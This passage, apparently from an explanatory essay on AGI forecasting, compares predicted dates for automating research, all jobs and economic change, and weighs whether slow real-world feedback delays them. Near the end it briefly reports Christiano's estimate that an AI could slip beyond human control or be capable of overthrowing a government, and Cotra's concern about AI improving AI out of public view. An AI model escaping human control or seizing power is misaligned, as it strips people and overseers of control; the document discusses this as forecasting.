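| AI automates digital research | Chips, test runs and long experiments | Probably 2027 (Lifland and colleagues); within a couple of years (Patel) |
| AI can do any job | Practice with people, organisations and machines | 35–65% before 2028 for white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues); 2030 for matching experts in every field (Patel); 2040 for full automation (Erdil's median) |
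| Large physical or economic change | Trials, construction, regulation and adoption | Decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) |

The need to learn in real time is least likely to delay the automation of digital research. The forecasts for 2027 may still be wrong, because trends can change and chips can run short, but the years it takes to train a doctor or test a drug are not a good reason to reject them.

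Whether the need to learn in real time would delay AI that can do any job depends partly on how well it must do those jobs from the start. An AI that learned as well as a good new employee would already have the general ability that most people mean by AGI, even if it still needed two years to become an excellent manager at a particular company. In that case, real-time learning would delay only its expertise. But if AGI has to match experienced experts in every field from the start, slow feedback could delay it for years, unless the experts' records contain enough of what they know.

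Ege Erdil's forecasts show how far apart these dates can be. Erdil co-wrote the estimate that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 years of tasks. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance before 2029 above 50%. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam. That would be impressive evidence of general learning from fast feedback, but it wouldn't test learning from slow feedback.

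Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for large economic change. Narayanan's slides put generative AI use at about 40% of American adults but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are out of date, but they show that many people can adopt a tool before it changes much of their work. Narayanan also notes that factories had to reorganise before they could benefit from electricity. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the pair expect gradual change over decades, driven by feedback between research and everyday use.

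Forecasters in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) likewise answered separate questions about a threefold acceleration of AI progress and about signs of the upheaval it might cause, such as an unprecedented rise in the world's energy consumption. AI progress could triple in speed for a year without much change in energy use, because power stations take time to build.

However, an AI could have enormous effects without transforming the whole economy. Even one powerful enough to overthrow the government might be worse than a nurse at calming a frightened patient. Cotra points out that automating the last job may have to wait for the most cautious hospital or law firm, while the first explosive consequences could appear anywhere. People who use AI to cause harm won't wait for regulators. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that even an AI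 trained entirely in a data centre could leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government at one in three within a year, if nobody slows down.

In 2025, Cotra worried most that companies would use AI almost entirely to improve AI, so the outside world would see little change until a very capable system suddenly appeared. Narayanan thought this unlikely because so much of the learning would have to happen through use. The acceleration at Anthropic makes the worry more realistic, though companies have also kept releasing products.
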